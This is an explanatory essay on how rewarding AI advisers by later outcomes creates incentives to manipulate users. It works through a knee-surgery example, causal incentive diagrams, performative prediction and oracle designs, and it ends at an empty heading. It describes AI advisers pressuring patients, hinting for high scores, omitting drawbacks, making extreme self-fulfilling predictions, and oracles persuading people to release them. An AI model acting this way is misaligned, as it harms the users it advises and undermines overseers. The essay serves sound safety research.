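# Legitimate and manipulative influence by AI advisers rewarded on outcomes

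## What it means to reward advice by its results

An AI adviser is a computer system that gives its user information, predictions or recommendations and leaves the decision and the action to them. Most of today's advisers are chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of human writing. Surveys and usage data suggest that up to a fifth of the people who use such models regularly ask them for personal advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Developers train these systems largely on how good an answer looks to whoever reads it at the time. They could instead train them on what happened afterwards, such as whether the user's pain went away or the new job worked out. An outcome reward is a training signal computed from events after the advice.

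Rewarding advice by its results is attractive because people want results from advice. But an adviser gets results by changing what people think and do, and some ways of doing that are manipulative. Manipulation is influence that is wrongful because of how it works on the person, though accounts differ on what makes it wrongful. If the reward depends only on results, an adviser gets the same reward for a result whether or not it used manipulation to produce it.

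### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The model produces an answer, a procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Developers repeat this cycle many times. The method is convenient because nobody has to write down what a good answer consists of. Its weakness is that the algorithm uses only the reward, so any feature of an answer that raises the reward on average tends to become more common, including features that nobody foresaw or wanted.

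In mathematics and programming, a machine can check the answer and score it. For most other questions, developers rely on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare candidate answers and mark the one they prefer, and training makes answers like it more likely. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue for chatbots built to serve long-term well-being. They grant that this method works where a rater can judge success at once, such as with working code. Their counterexample is a user who keeps asking what to make of somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, raters prefer the comforting reply. No single reply is wrong, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation, and no rater sees the whole series.

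Much advice about health, careers and money can't be judged when it is given. Nobody knows at the time whether knee surgery will help or whether quitting a job will turn out to be a good career move. Two investment funds whose yearly fees differ by a fraction of a percentage point look nearly alike to the buyer, but the loss from the higher fee builds up over thirty years of compounding.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured what can go wrong when training rewards first impressions. They trained small open language models as shopping assistants, with a larger model playing the customers. Only the assistant could see the full table of product features, so the customer had to ask about them. One version learned from ratings that the simulated customers gave before they found out what they had bought. In one example, it claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer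 required, when neither did. Human participants who then tried an assistant trained this way initially rated it 3.74 out of 5. After they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the rating fell to 2.65. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to keep or return the item, was 0.64. Another version learned from ratings given after a simulated look at the outcome. Its initial rating was similar (3.69), but its rating held steady in hindsight (3.71) and its regret rate was only 0.23.

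Findings of this kind support judging advice after its consequences are known. Silver and Sutton (2025), both pioneers of reinforcement learning, go furthest in that direction in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object to human "prejudgement", in which an expert rates advice before its consequences are known, because the system then cannot discover strategies the expert would have rated poorly. They would rather base the reward on what happens after the advice is given. A health assistant could learn from resting heart rate, sleep and activity; a language tutor could learn from exam results; and a system that recommends medication could learn from the user's report of how much a headache hurts.

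Anderson and colleagues more modestly propose opt-in follow-up questions days or weeks after the conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate advisers, and would train on them only where researchers had validated the measure. They concede that follow-up answers are sparse and can be biased, that collecting them at scale could turn into surveillance, and that an adviser aimed at somebody's long-term good may become paternalistic.

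### From message to reward

Delayed feedback already works for forecasting. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes how to train language models on predictions about real events once the outcomes are known, and reports substantial gains in accuracy and calibration (how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies). The method relies on outcomes that are "independent of the model". But advice is meant to change what happens next, so the adviser influences the result it is later scored on.

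A user with chronic knee pain asks an adviser whether to choose surgery or physiotherapy. The adviser describes the two treatments and perhaps recommends one. Its message changes the user's beliefs about the odds of success or the length of the recovery, and possibly the user's priorities, such as how heavily to weigh several weeks off work against a chance of walking without pain. The user makes a decision based on these beliefs and priorities. The outcome, after months of treatment, is whether the knee hurts less. Six months after the conversation, the user enters a pain score in an app, on a scale where a higher number means less pain, and the training software converts the score into reward.

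The chain runs from message to beliefs and priorities, then to decision, outcome, measurement and reward. The training algorithm has only the two ends of it, the text the model produced and a number that arrived half a year later. If a certain phrasing is associated with higher numbers across thousands of users, training makes that phrasing more common, without any information about which link carried the effect. The arrangement also gives the adviser a stake, meaning that it or its developer gains if one decision or outcome occurs rather than another. The adviser has a stake in the pain score in the same way that a salesman on commission has a stake in the sale.

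A developer might want to deal with this by rule and forbid the adviser to influence the user at all. But suppose the user is leaning towards surgery, and physiotherapy would serve them far better. Under such a rule the adviser would have to keep that back, precisely because the information would change the decision. The rule permits only advice that changes no decision, and advice that changes no decision has no value beyond reassurance. (Small decisions count here too, such as whether to keep up the exercises in the fifth week.)

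It is also a mistake to treat every change in the user as damage. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that people change without anybody manipulating them, and that many changes are good for them, as when a news service brings a reader's beliefs up to date. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), a paper on how to pay for advice, proposes that advice should influence the decision but "must not write its own answer key". On this view, the influence to guard against is the advice's effect on the adviser's own grade. This is harder to apply to the knee than it sounds, because advice that influences the decision also affects the grade. Good advice improves the choice, which improves the knee and so raises the score.

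Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave 2,302 people in Britain a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, against 59.5% of the control group. The figure stayed above 60% even for the advice that was most consequential and hardest to reverse. Their well-being, however, was no better than the control group's. These findings rest on self-reports after a single conversation. People are also selective to some extent. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few participants adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. Still, people seem to follow chatbot advice often enough that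 a training process favouring messages they act on would have many to reinforce.

### How the score can rise

The developer in the knee example hopes that better choices will raise scores. This would happen if the message gave the user accurate information about their knee and the user then picked the treatment that suits it.

Pressure may be easier to learn. If surgery tends to produce higher scores at six months, messages that push everybody towards it will raise the average. But some of those people will have good reasons to avoid an operation, such as a small child to lift or a job they can't take time off from, and a pain score doesn't measure these. An adviser graded earlier, while surgical patients were still recovering, might learn to push patients away from surgery.

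The score can also rise without any change in the knee if the message changes how the user reports pain. A user who has learned to expect some soreness may call the same sensation mild, and one who has grown attached to the adviser may be reluctant to give it a low score. Luettgau and colleagues could not rule out a similar problem in their study. People who said they had followed the chatbot's advice also reported larger gains in well-being, but the pattern was just as strong for advice about hobbies, and some participants may have reported both because they thought the study expected it. Such a change is not always a trick, since someone who comes to mind the pain less is, in one real sense, better off.

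An adviser can also improve results by making users more obedient. Physiotherapy works poorly for people who skip it, so a message that gets the user to stick to the plan can do good. But a user who has stopped asking questions will also stick to it. In an exploratory analysis of the British trial, users followed advice more often when the chatbot's replies contained flattery, which suggests that compliance does not depend on the quality of the reasons. The researchers did not vary flattery experimentally, and they warn against concluding that it caused the difference.

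Finally, other people can raise the score. The message may get the user to ask a relative to take over the housework, or a surgeon to operate sooner. Steven Byrnes (2025), who works on how to give AI systems safe motivations, gives more extreme examples in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton. A system might bribe the examiner to improve a Spanish learner's result, or fasten a fitness tracker to a paint shaker to raise the step count. These examples assume a powerful system that acts in the world on its own. An adviser confined to text would have to find somebody to do such things for it, which makes them less likely but doesn't affect the milder cases.

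We can learn little from an outcome score about how it came about, as a clinical trial illustrates. In *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 201 patients at a Texas clinic who were considering knee replacement to two groups. Both groups received educational material, and one also answered questions about their preferences and saw an AI system's prediction of what surgery would do for them. The system had been trained on the records of more than 700,000 earlier knee-replacement patients, without any outcome reward. At three months the two groups rated their knees about equally. At six to nine months the group with the AI tool averaged 69.5 on a 100-point scale of knee health, and the other group averaged 47.0.

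The natural explanation is that the tool led to better choices, and there is some evidence for this. Treatment matched the preferences of 91% of the patients with the tool, against 76% of the others. But surgery rates, at 24.8% and 15.0% respectively, did not differ significantly, though the trial was too small to settle the matter. Among patients with the tool, those who had surgery and those who did not reported very similar results. The researchers suggest that the tool may have helped through engagement, expectations and adherence to treatment plans. Patients also knew which group they were in, and they scored their own knees. The gain may well be entirely real, and the patients with the tool regretted their decisions less. But an algorithm that received only the score of 69.5 would reinforce whatever had produced it, including better expectations and more favourable reporting.

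### Users, choices and events

Steering means choosing a message because it moves the user or events towards the rewarded result, whether or not the user has good reason to go there. That result may still be right for the user. An adviser can steer without planning to, if training kept a kind of message because of its effect on the score. Training may also never produce such messages, since, as Carroll and colleagues stress, a reward that favours some behaviour does not guarantee it.

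An adviser can steer the user's beliefs and wants. It might overstate the success rate of surgery, or talk at such length about life without pain that the user's other concerns fade. It can also steer the user's choice while leaving beliefs and wants largely unchanged. Carroll and colleagues mention organ donation, where registrations rise greatly when the form enrols people by default, because opting out takes effort. Ending a message with a surgical appointment that stands unless the user cancels it works the same way. Or the adviser can steer events in the world, through the surgeon, the relative or the app that collects the score.

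A safeguard against one of these can miss the others. Checking every sentence for truth would catch the inflated success rate but not the ready-made appointment, which contains no false sentence. Asking the user to confirm each decision would address the appointment, but it would not help a user who has already come to want whatever scores well. Neither precaution would prevent a call to the surgeon's office. Changes in the user are also hard to classify because, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, preferences are hard to separate cleanly from beliefs. The knee patient who no longer minds a long recovery may have learned that it is easier than it looked, or may have come to care less about the months it takes.

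## How a reward for results favours steering

In the earlier knee example, the patient's later pain score sets the adviser's reward. A message's expected reward is the average reward it would bring if many similar users received it. Training favours messages with a high expected reward, so it matters what can raise that average.

### The expected reward of a message

Write m for the message, d for the user's decision and R for the reward. The vertical bar means "given".

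E[R | m] = Σ_d P(d | m) × E[R | d, m]

Each decision the user might make has a probability after the message and an average reward that follows it. The expected reward for the message is the sum, across all these decisions, of the probability multiplied by the average reward.

The message appears twice on the right-hand side. It affects P(d | m), the chance that the user picks each treatment. It can also affect E[R | d, m], the average score that follows a given treatment. That score depends on how well the knee heals and on how the patient then reports it. If y stands for the actual state of the knee, and the treatment affects the report only through the knee, then

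E[R | d, m] = Σ_y P(y | d, m) × E[R | y, m]

A message that gets a patient to keep up the exercises changes P(y | d, m), the chance of a good recovery. A message that makes the patient score more generously changes E[R | y, m], the expected score for the same knee recovery. The choice of treatment is a third factor. Training can raise the expected reward through any of the three that a message can affect, and it favours equal increases equally, whichever factor they come from.

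### Two patients with the same score

Suppose surgery leads to an average score of 70 and physiotherapy to 60. If the adviser describes the two treatments plainly, the user has a 0.3 chance of choosing surgery, and the expected reward is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 60 = 63. If the adviser instead presses for surgery, the chance rises to 0.9 and the expected reward to 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 60 = 69.

The pressure that adds those six points can help one patient and harm another. Patient B cares only about what the score is supposed to measure, so the pressure is worth six points to B. Patient A has a small child to lift and a job that allows little time off. With these burdens included, A values surgery at 55 on the same scale and physiotherapy at 60. The plain description gives A an expected value of 0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 60 = 58.5. Under pressure this falls to 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 60 = 55.5. A loses three points,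 but the adviser's expected reward is still 69 because it does not include A's burdens.

When a message raises the chance of surgery, the expected reward changes by the increase times the gap in scores (here 0.6 × 10 = 6). The value to the patient changes by the same increase times the gap in the patient's own valuations, which gives 0.6 × 10 = 6 for B and 0.6 × −5 = −3 for A. The expected reward rises in a straight line with the chance of surgery, so it is highest when surgery is certain. Any message that leaves patients some real chance of deciding against an operation therefore keeps the expected reward below that maximum, by seven points for the plain description.

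The score can also go up without any change in treatment or in how well patients' knees recover. A message might describe the treatments plainly and then mention that high scores help keep the service free. If this adds 8 points to what patients would otherwise have reported, the expected reward is 71, which is higher than the reward from pressure.

| Message | Chance of surgery | Expected reward | Value to A | Value to B |
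|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 0.3 | 63 | 58.5 | 63 |
| Pressure towards surgery | 0.9 | 69 | 55.5 | 69 |
| Plain description with a hint to score high | 0.3 | 71 | 58.5 | 63 |
| Pressure with a hint to score high | 0.9 | 77 | 55.5 | 69 |

Good advice also raises the reward, which makes the problem easy to overlook. Suppose a clinic sees equal numbers of patients like A and patients like B. A frank account of the ten-point difference and of the burdens of surgery might raise the B patients' probability of choosing surgery to 0.9 and leave the A patients' at 0.3. The average reward would then rise from 63 to 66, and the average value to patients would also rise by three points. Pressuring everybody would raise the average reward to 69 but the average value to patients by only 1.5 points, because the A patients' losses would cancel half of the B patients' gains. Training on the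 score would therefore favour frank advice over the plain description, and pressure over frank advice. A developer who checked only whether patients were better off on average than before would find an improvement with either frank advice or pressure.

### From higher reward to more common messages

A kind of message that is rare at first can quickly become dominant. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to write for simulated customers, voters and social media users. One of their methods reinforces whichever of two candidate messages the audience prefers.

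The same process applies to the knee example, with average pain scores in place of the audience's votes. Suppose one message in ten presses for surgery and the others are plain. At least one of the two candidates will press for surgery 19% of the time, and whenever that happens, a pressing message wins. If the model learns to reproduce the winners, 19% of its messages will press for surgery in the next round. The share then grows to 34%, 57%, 81% and, after five rounds in all, 97%. Real training is slower and less regular, because scores also vary for many reasons unrelated to the message.

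### Drawing the incentive

The sum is useful when somebody knows the probabilities, but developers of a real adviser mostly won't. They are more likely to know which variables affect which. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, showed that a lot can be worked out from that alone.

They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows represent direct causal influence and never form a loop. A decision node represents the AI system's choice. A utility node, which has no outgoing arrows, represents the quantity that training maximises. Every other relevant variable is a structure node. In the knee example, the decision node is the adviser's message. The patient's choice of treatment is a structure node because the adviser doesn't make it.

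```
                  C
                  |
                  v
[M] ----> V ----> D ----> Y ----> S ----> <R>
          |       |               ^
          |       +----> W        |
          |                       |
          +-----------------------+
```

Here M is the message, V the patient's views (beliefs and priorities), D the choice of treatment, Y the state of the knee, S the score the patient enters and R the reward. C is the patient's circumstances, such as the small child, and W the burdens that follow from the treatment. A long arrow runs from V to S because expectations and goodwill affect how people report pain. A fuller drawing would have more arrows, such as one straight from M to D if the adviser booked an operation that would go ahead unless the patient cancelled it.

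An instrumental control incentive is an incentive to influence a variable because doing so raises the reward. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains the test for it with a thought experiment in which the system makes its decision in two copies. The first copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the second affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if changing the first copy alone would change the reward.

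In symbols, let X be the variable and m′ some alternative message, and let X(m′) be the value that X would have taken had the adviser sent m′. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal way of choosing messages,

E[R with X set to X(m′)] ≠ E[R]

where both averages are conditional on what the adviser knows about the patient. Suppose the adviser can only choose between the plain description and the pressure. The pressure is optimal, with an expected reward of 69. Keep that message, but let the patient choose treatment as they would have after the plain description. The expected reward drops to 63, so there is an incentive to influence D. Next keep the message and the choice, but replace the burdens W with those that would have followed the plain description. The reward stays at 69, and there is no incentive to influence W.

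Often the drawing settles the matter without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the system's decision to X and on from X to the reward:

M ⇢ X ⇢ R

A dashed arrow stands for a chain of any length. If no chain leads from M to X, changing the message does not change X. If no chain leads from X to R, changing X does not change the reward. In either case the incentive is impossible, however capable the system is. If both chains exist, some set of numbers produces the incentive. In the simplest case, each variable on the path copies the one before it, so the message in effect sets the reward.

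V, D, Y and S all lie on such a path, but the circumstances C do not, because no arrow leads from the message to them. The adviser would score higher if patient A had no child to lift, but it cannot arrange that. An earlier definition counted such cases as incentives. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this definition would give a chess program an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so.

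W is off the path for the opposite reason. The message affects the burdens through the choice of treatment, but the burdens don't affect the reward. Patient A's trouble at home is therefore a side effect in the strict sense, because the adviser has no incentive to cause it or to avoid it.

The criterion is most useful when it rules out an incentive. If the clinic replaced the pain score with a scan that a machine reads, the arrow from V to S would disappear, and so would any gain from flattering the patient into a better report. The path through the choice of treatment would remain, and the clinic would no longer be measuring the pain that the treatment was meant to relieve.

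The criterion does not separate good influence from bad. Accurate information about recovery times and exaggerated claims about them both affect R through the same path, from M through V and D. Removing that path would remove the adviser's incentive to inform as well as its incentive to exaggerate. The analysis also does not measure the strength of an incentive, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, so it treats a path worth six points the same as one worth a hundredth of a point. It also depends on a correct diagram. The arrow from S to R is reliable because the developer built it, but V combines beliefs and priorities, and Carroll and colleagues warn that the right nodes for a given training setup can be ambiguous.

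### Putting the missing values into the reward

An obvious fix is to include the missing burdens in the reward. Patient A values surgery at 15 points less than its score, so the developer could subtract 15 points from A's score after an operation. The expected reward for advising A would then match A's own valuations, at 58.5 with the plain description and 55.5 with pressure, so pressure would no longer increase the expected reward.

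For patient B the right deduction is zero, so the developer needs a number for each patient. Suppose the app asks each patient for it after the conversation. A message could then persuade A to rate the burdens at 5 points instead of 15, and surgery would count as 65 in the reward. If the message also pressed for surgery, its expected reward would be 0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 60 = 64.5, against 58.5 for the plain description. The added term therefore creates a new incentive to change how much A minds the burdens.

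Asking before the conversation prevents the message from changing the number, but the number then can't take account of anything A learns. If A believed that recovery takes three months and the adviser correctly explains that it takes six weeks, the old deduction is too large, and the reward penalises an operation that A now has good reason to want. To correct this, the developer would have to specify which changes in A's priorities are improvements and which are damage, and so decide what A ought to want.

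Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call this an "unenviable task". They use the term "delicate state" for a part of the world, like A's priorities, that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. They give five reasons why such a reward can be hard to write. First, there may be no right ranking of the possible states, or it may be unethical to set one, as with people's political views. Second, a ranking may exist that we would not trust developers to describe. Third, the developer may be unable to enforce the reward, because the system can alter the mechanism that applies it. Fourth, the law may forbid the reward, as it might where a system would profit from moving a market price. Fifth, the institution may want the system to leave the matter alone, much as judges apply the law without regard to political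 consequences. A patient's priorities raise the first two difficulties, and a score that the patient reports raises the third.

Leaving the patient's priorities out of the reward doesn't remove the incentive to change them. The pain score already leaves them out, yet the adviser still gains by changing them because they affect the choice of treatment, which affects the score. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point in general terms and propose path-specific objectives, which give no reward for effects that pass through the delicate state, here the patient's priorities.

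Extra terms in the reward help where the developer can state the right answer in advance. For example, nobody thinks an adviser should fish for high scores, and deducting more than 8 points for every message that does so would outweigh the gain from the hint, provided the developer can reliably recognise such messages. But there is no comparable rule for how much a parent should mind going six weeks without lifting a child.

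### Incentive and learned behaviour

This analysis concerns the objective, which a trained model might not act on. The definition of an instrumental control incentive refers to optimal behaviour, and trained models are not optimal. Carey and colleagues describe incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict behaviour that assumes a system is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals.

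Carroll and colleagues list several possible obstacles: too little data, too little training, a model with too little capacity, and training that settles on a decent strategy that no small change improves. In the knee example, a lack of data alone could be enough. Suppose individual scores typically lie about 20 points from the average (a standard deviation of 20). A developer comparing the plain and pressing messages would need about 90 patients for each before a six-point gap reached two standard errors, the usual threshold for telling a difference from chance. For the eight-point hint, about 50 would do. A pilot with a few dozen patients might reinforce neither, or reinforce one by luck, whereas a service with millions of users would have far more data than it needed. Training also can't reinforce a pressing message if the model never writes one, so the share of such messages would stay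 at zero however many rounds the developer ran.

The incentive to steer also depends on how easily the user can be influenced. If pressure raised the chance of surgery only from 0.30 to 0.32, it would earn a fifth of a point, which would probably be too small to detect through the noise in the scores. An adviser that patients trust more can gain more from pressure. So can one trained over a long series of conversations, because a longer horizon gives more opportunities for manipulation, as Carroll and colleagues point out. A message in the first week could earn nothing itself but shift the patient's priorities enough for a later message to work.

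A model may manipulate people even without a reward for doing so, because it learned to write from human texts that contain manipulation. Removing the incentive therefore does not guarantee that a model will not manipulate, although Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulation that AI systems learn in practice.

Models have learned to act on such incentives, at least with simulated people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a model whose users rated it more highly after they took a harmful action. The model learned to leave out the action's drawbacks. El and Zou found that training for sales, votes or engagement increased misrepresentation, disinformation and other harmful content in nine cases out of ten.

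## Why an AI that only predicts or advises can still steer

One proposal for keeping a powerful AI system safe is to build it as an oracle, a system that only answers questions. An oracle affects the world only through its answers, and developers can build it without long-term goals, as *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) points out. An AI adviser is already close to an oracle because it leaves every action to the user.

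But users act on the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, imagine a system in a perfect box that only its answers can leave, and note that those answers still change the world. The restriction removes the system's own means of acting but doesn't change its aim. The adviser in the knee example could only produce text, yet pressure raised its expected reward from 63 to 69 because patients and surgeons acted on its advice.

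Armstrong and O'Rourke make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would get people to release it, and release brings the highest possible reward. A system that maximises reward then gives that answer. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites an earlier paper by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for the similar point that isolating an oracle guarantees little if its aims differ from its users' aims.

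A developer could also change the aim, rewarding the system for accurate predictions instead of good knees. The system would still have an incentive to influence what happens whenever its prediction affects the outcome.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A performative prediction changes the probability of what it predicts because people act on it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of the field, gives several examples. A navigation app predicts that a side road will be fastest after a concert, and so many drivers take the road that it jams. A bank's model predicts that a customer will default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate, hoping to prove the predictions wrong by helping those pupils.

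The effect on a predictor's incentives is easiest to see in a model with only a prediction x, a later observation y that depends on x, and the squared error (x − y)², which the system is trained to minimize. Suppose a user asks whether physiotherapy will have fixed their knee in six months. Let y be 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't, and let x be the probability the system states. Optimistic predictions encourage people to keep up their exercises, so the real chance of recovery, q, rises with x. Say q = 0.3 + 0.5x for a user with a mild injury and q = 0.2 + 0.5x for one with a severe injury.

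A prediction is self-consistent if it is still right after the user has read it. In the mild case that is 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. In the severe case it is 0.4. The average squared error has two parts:

E[(x − y)²] = (x − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (x − q)² measures how far the prediction x is from the real chance of recovery, q. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the recovery is, and it shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1. A system can therefore lower its error by predicting more accurately or by making the outcome easier to predict.

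| Injury | Prediction | Real chance of recovery | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Mild | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Severe | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Severe | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

In both cases, an extreme prediction gives a lower error than the honest one or any other. The system tells the user with the mild injury that recovery is certain, which is false but helps. It tells the user with the severe injury that recovery is impossible, so that user gives up on the exercises and has half the chance of recovery they would have had with an honest answer. Squared error rewards the system for making the outcome predictable, whether or not the knee heals.

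### Choosing a better scoring rule

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. This guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines how much of the guarantee still holds when the forecast does affect the outcome.

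They found that for any strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the true probabilities earn the highest expected payment), there are situations where exactly one prediction is self-consistent but another earns more. Under fairly mild assumptions, the highest-earning prediction is almost never self-consistent.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that if there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is bounded, a suitable rule can bring the best report as close to self-consistency as one likes. Bounded influence means that moving the forecast by some amount moves the real probabilities by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. The rule works by penalizing the same mistake much more at some probabilities than at others. They say that it might have to pay a human expert millions of dollars near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. They prove that every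 rule with this accuracy has this disparity, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. An AI system trained with such a rule might predict well near two-thirds and badly near one-half.

With three or more possible outcomes, even this is impossible. Every rule leaves some error, and when the influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the influence. Most advice has more than two possible outcomes. For example, a knee can heal fully, partly or not at all.

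Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random situations with five outcomes and the quadratic rule, which is equivalent to squared error, and obtained results for 948. On average, the best-scoring report was 0.100 away from the true probabilities and 0.152 away from the self-consistent prediction. An error of 0.100 is like shifting seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In these toy situations, the influence is linear and the forecaster knows exactly how people will react, so the results show how large the incentive can be, not how far a trained model would act on it.

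Several self-consistent predictions may exist at once. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Any of 10%, 60% or 90% would prove accurate if published. The average squared error is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, and 0.24 at 60%, so of these three predictions, an AI would score best with either 10% or 90%, and equally well whether the bank probably survives or probably fails.

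Another remedy is to hold the observed outcomes fixed during training and move the prediction towards them. The incentive to steer arises when training compares the total scores of different predictions, because each total includes the prediction's effect on the world. In the mild case, if the system starts by predicting 1.0, 80% of such users recover and training moves the prediction to 0.8. Then 70% recover, then 65%, and the predictions settle at 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues show that procedures of this kind lead to self-consistent predictions under suitable conditions. If there are several such predictions, as with the bank, which one the public gets depends on the starting point and other accidents of training.

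### Hiding the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle breaks the link between the answer and the reward. Occasionally, at random, the system's answer goes to an automatic scorer and no human ever reads it. They call this an erasure. The scorer waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. In every other case people read the answer and the oracle gets nothing:

R = I × S(F, o)

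Here I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule that compares the answer o with the true value F. The oracle earns reward only when nobody reads the answer, so it gains nothing by using the answer to influence people and does best by stating what would happen if nobody read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the same idea in a diagram with two copies of the world, and people read the answer in only one of them. The reward depends only on the copy in which nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the real world.

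Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. When the oracle announced a prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. The oracle, a small neural network, learned to predict the profits in erased cases almost perfectly, but its public predictions stayed wrong. For example, it predicted 6 for a company that would have earned 6 without an announcement, and the company then earned 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have been exactly right, but the oracle's training didn't reward it for making that prediction.

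This kind of error is welcome in warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future dangers want self-defeating predictions, because they hope to prevent what the oracle predicts. It also describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the system's planning model, so nobody has to withhold real answers.

The error matters more for personal advice. If the user with the mild injury would have a 50% chance of recovery without any prediction, the counterfactual oracle predicts 0.5, but reading that prediction raises the real chance to 0.55. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, one in which the user never read it.

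Erasures also have drawbacks. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the question "will this medical treatment work" gets a useful answer only if somebody still tries the treatment after an erasure. Some patients would therefore have to go through surgery or physiotherapy without the advice they asked for. If one answer in a hundred were erased, a thousand training cases would take a hundred thousand questions. Nobody may put an erased question to a second oracle either, because the first would then be predicting a world shaped by the second one's answer. That condition is hard to meet when a user who gets no answer can ask another chatbot.

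Erasure can also help measure a prediction's influence. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a version that only predicts the next observation and needs no reward function. It can make one prediction with the erasure and another without it. The gap between them shows how much the outcome could change if someone reads the answer. In the mild case, the two predictions would be 0.5 and 0.6. The gap doesn't show whether the influence is good or bad.

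### Shortening the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no". A list this short probably contains nothing that could persuade anyone to release a dangerous system. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, the low-bandwidth oracle can be rewarded for what happens after people follow its advice. In one example, the oracle names the research project most likely to succeed, and its users fund that project and another picked at random. The oracle's reward depends on how much better its choice does than the random one.

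The reward has to cover one question at a time. Otherwise the oracle could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together. Splitting a long answer between two oracles creates the same risk. If the longest safe message has five bits, two oracles that supply five bits each can together deliver any of 1,024 messages, some of which may be unsafe. Users therefore have to check each part before asking for the next.

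This design protects against persuasive text, but a recommendation can be a single word. If the knee adviser may say only "surgery" or "physiotherapy", it can no longer dwell on life without pain or hint that high scores keep the service free. But surgery still averages 70 points and physiotherapy 60, so the adviser earns more reward on average by saying "surgery" to everyone who might listen, including the parent who would be better off without an operation. Armstrong and O'Rourke themselves warn against questions where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely, because the oracle is then determining the outcome more than describing it.

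### Forecasts for each possible action

Often a prediction changes the outcome because people choose a different action after reading it. The system can then give a separate forecast for each action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with Covid-19. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeds one-half, and distancing always prevents them. A forecast above one-half leads to few cases, and a forecast of one-half or less leads to many, so no single probability can be right. The forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" stays correct after the government reads it.

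The method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action it conditions on. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables affect which, we can't be sure a correct forecast exists unless this condition holds. An adviser could tell the knee patient to expect 70 points after surgery and 60 after physiotherapy, but the physiotherapy forecast may affect how hard the patient exercises. The adviser could split that forecast into one figure for people who exercise four times a week and another for people who stop after a month. Even then, expectations would still affect how patients report their pain.

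A conditional forecast also suits an adviser because it leaves the choice to the user, who can weigh the ten-point difference against six weeks without lifting a child. But how to reward the adviser remains unsettled. Ordinary scoring rules can still favour false forecasts here, partly because the forecast influences which action people take, and only the part about that action can be checked.

### Keeping consequences out of training

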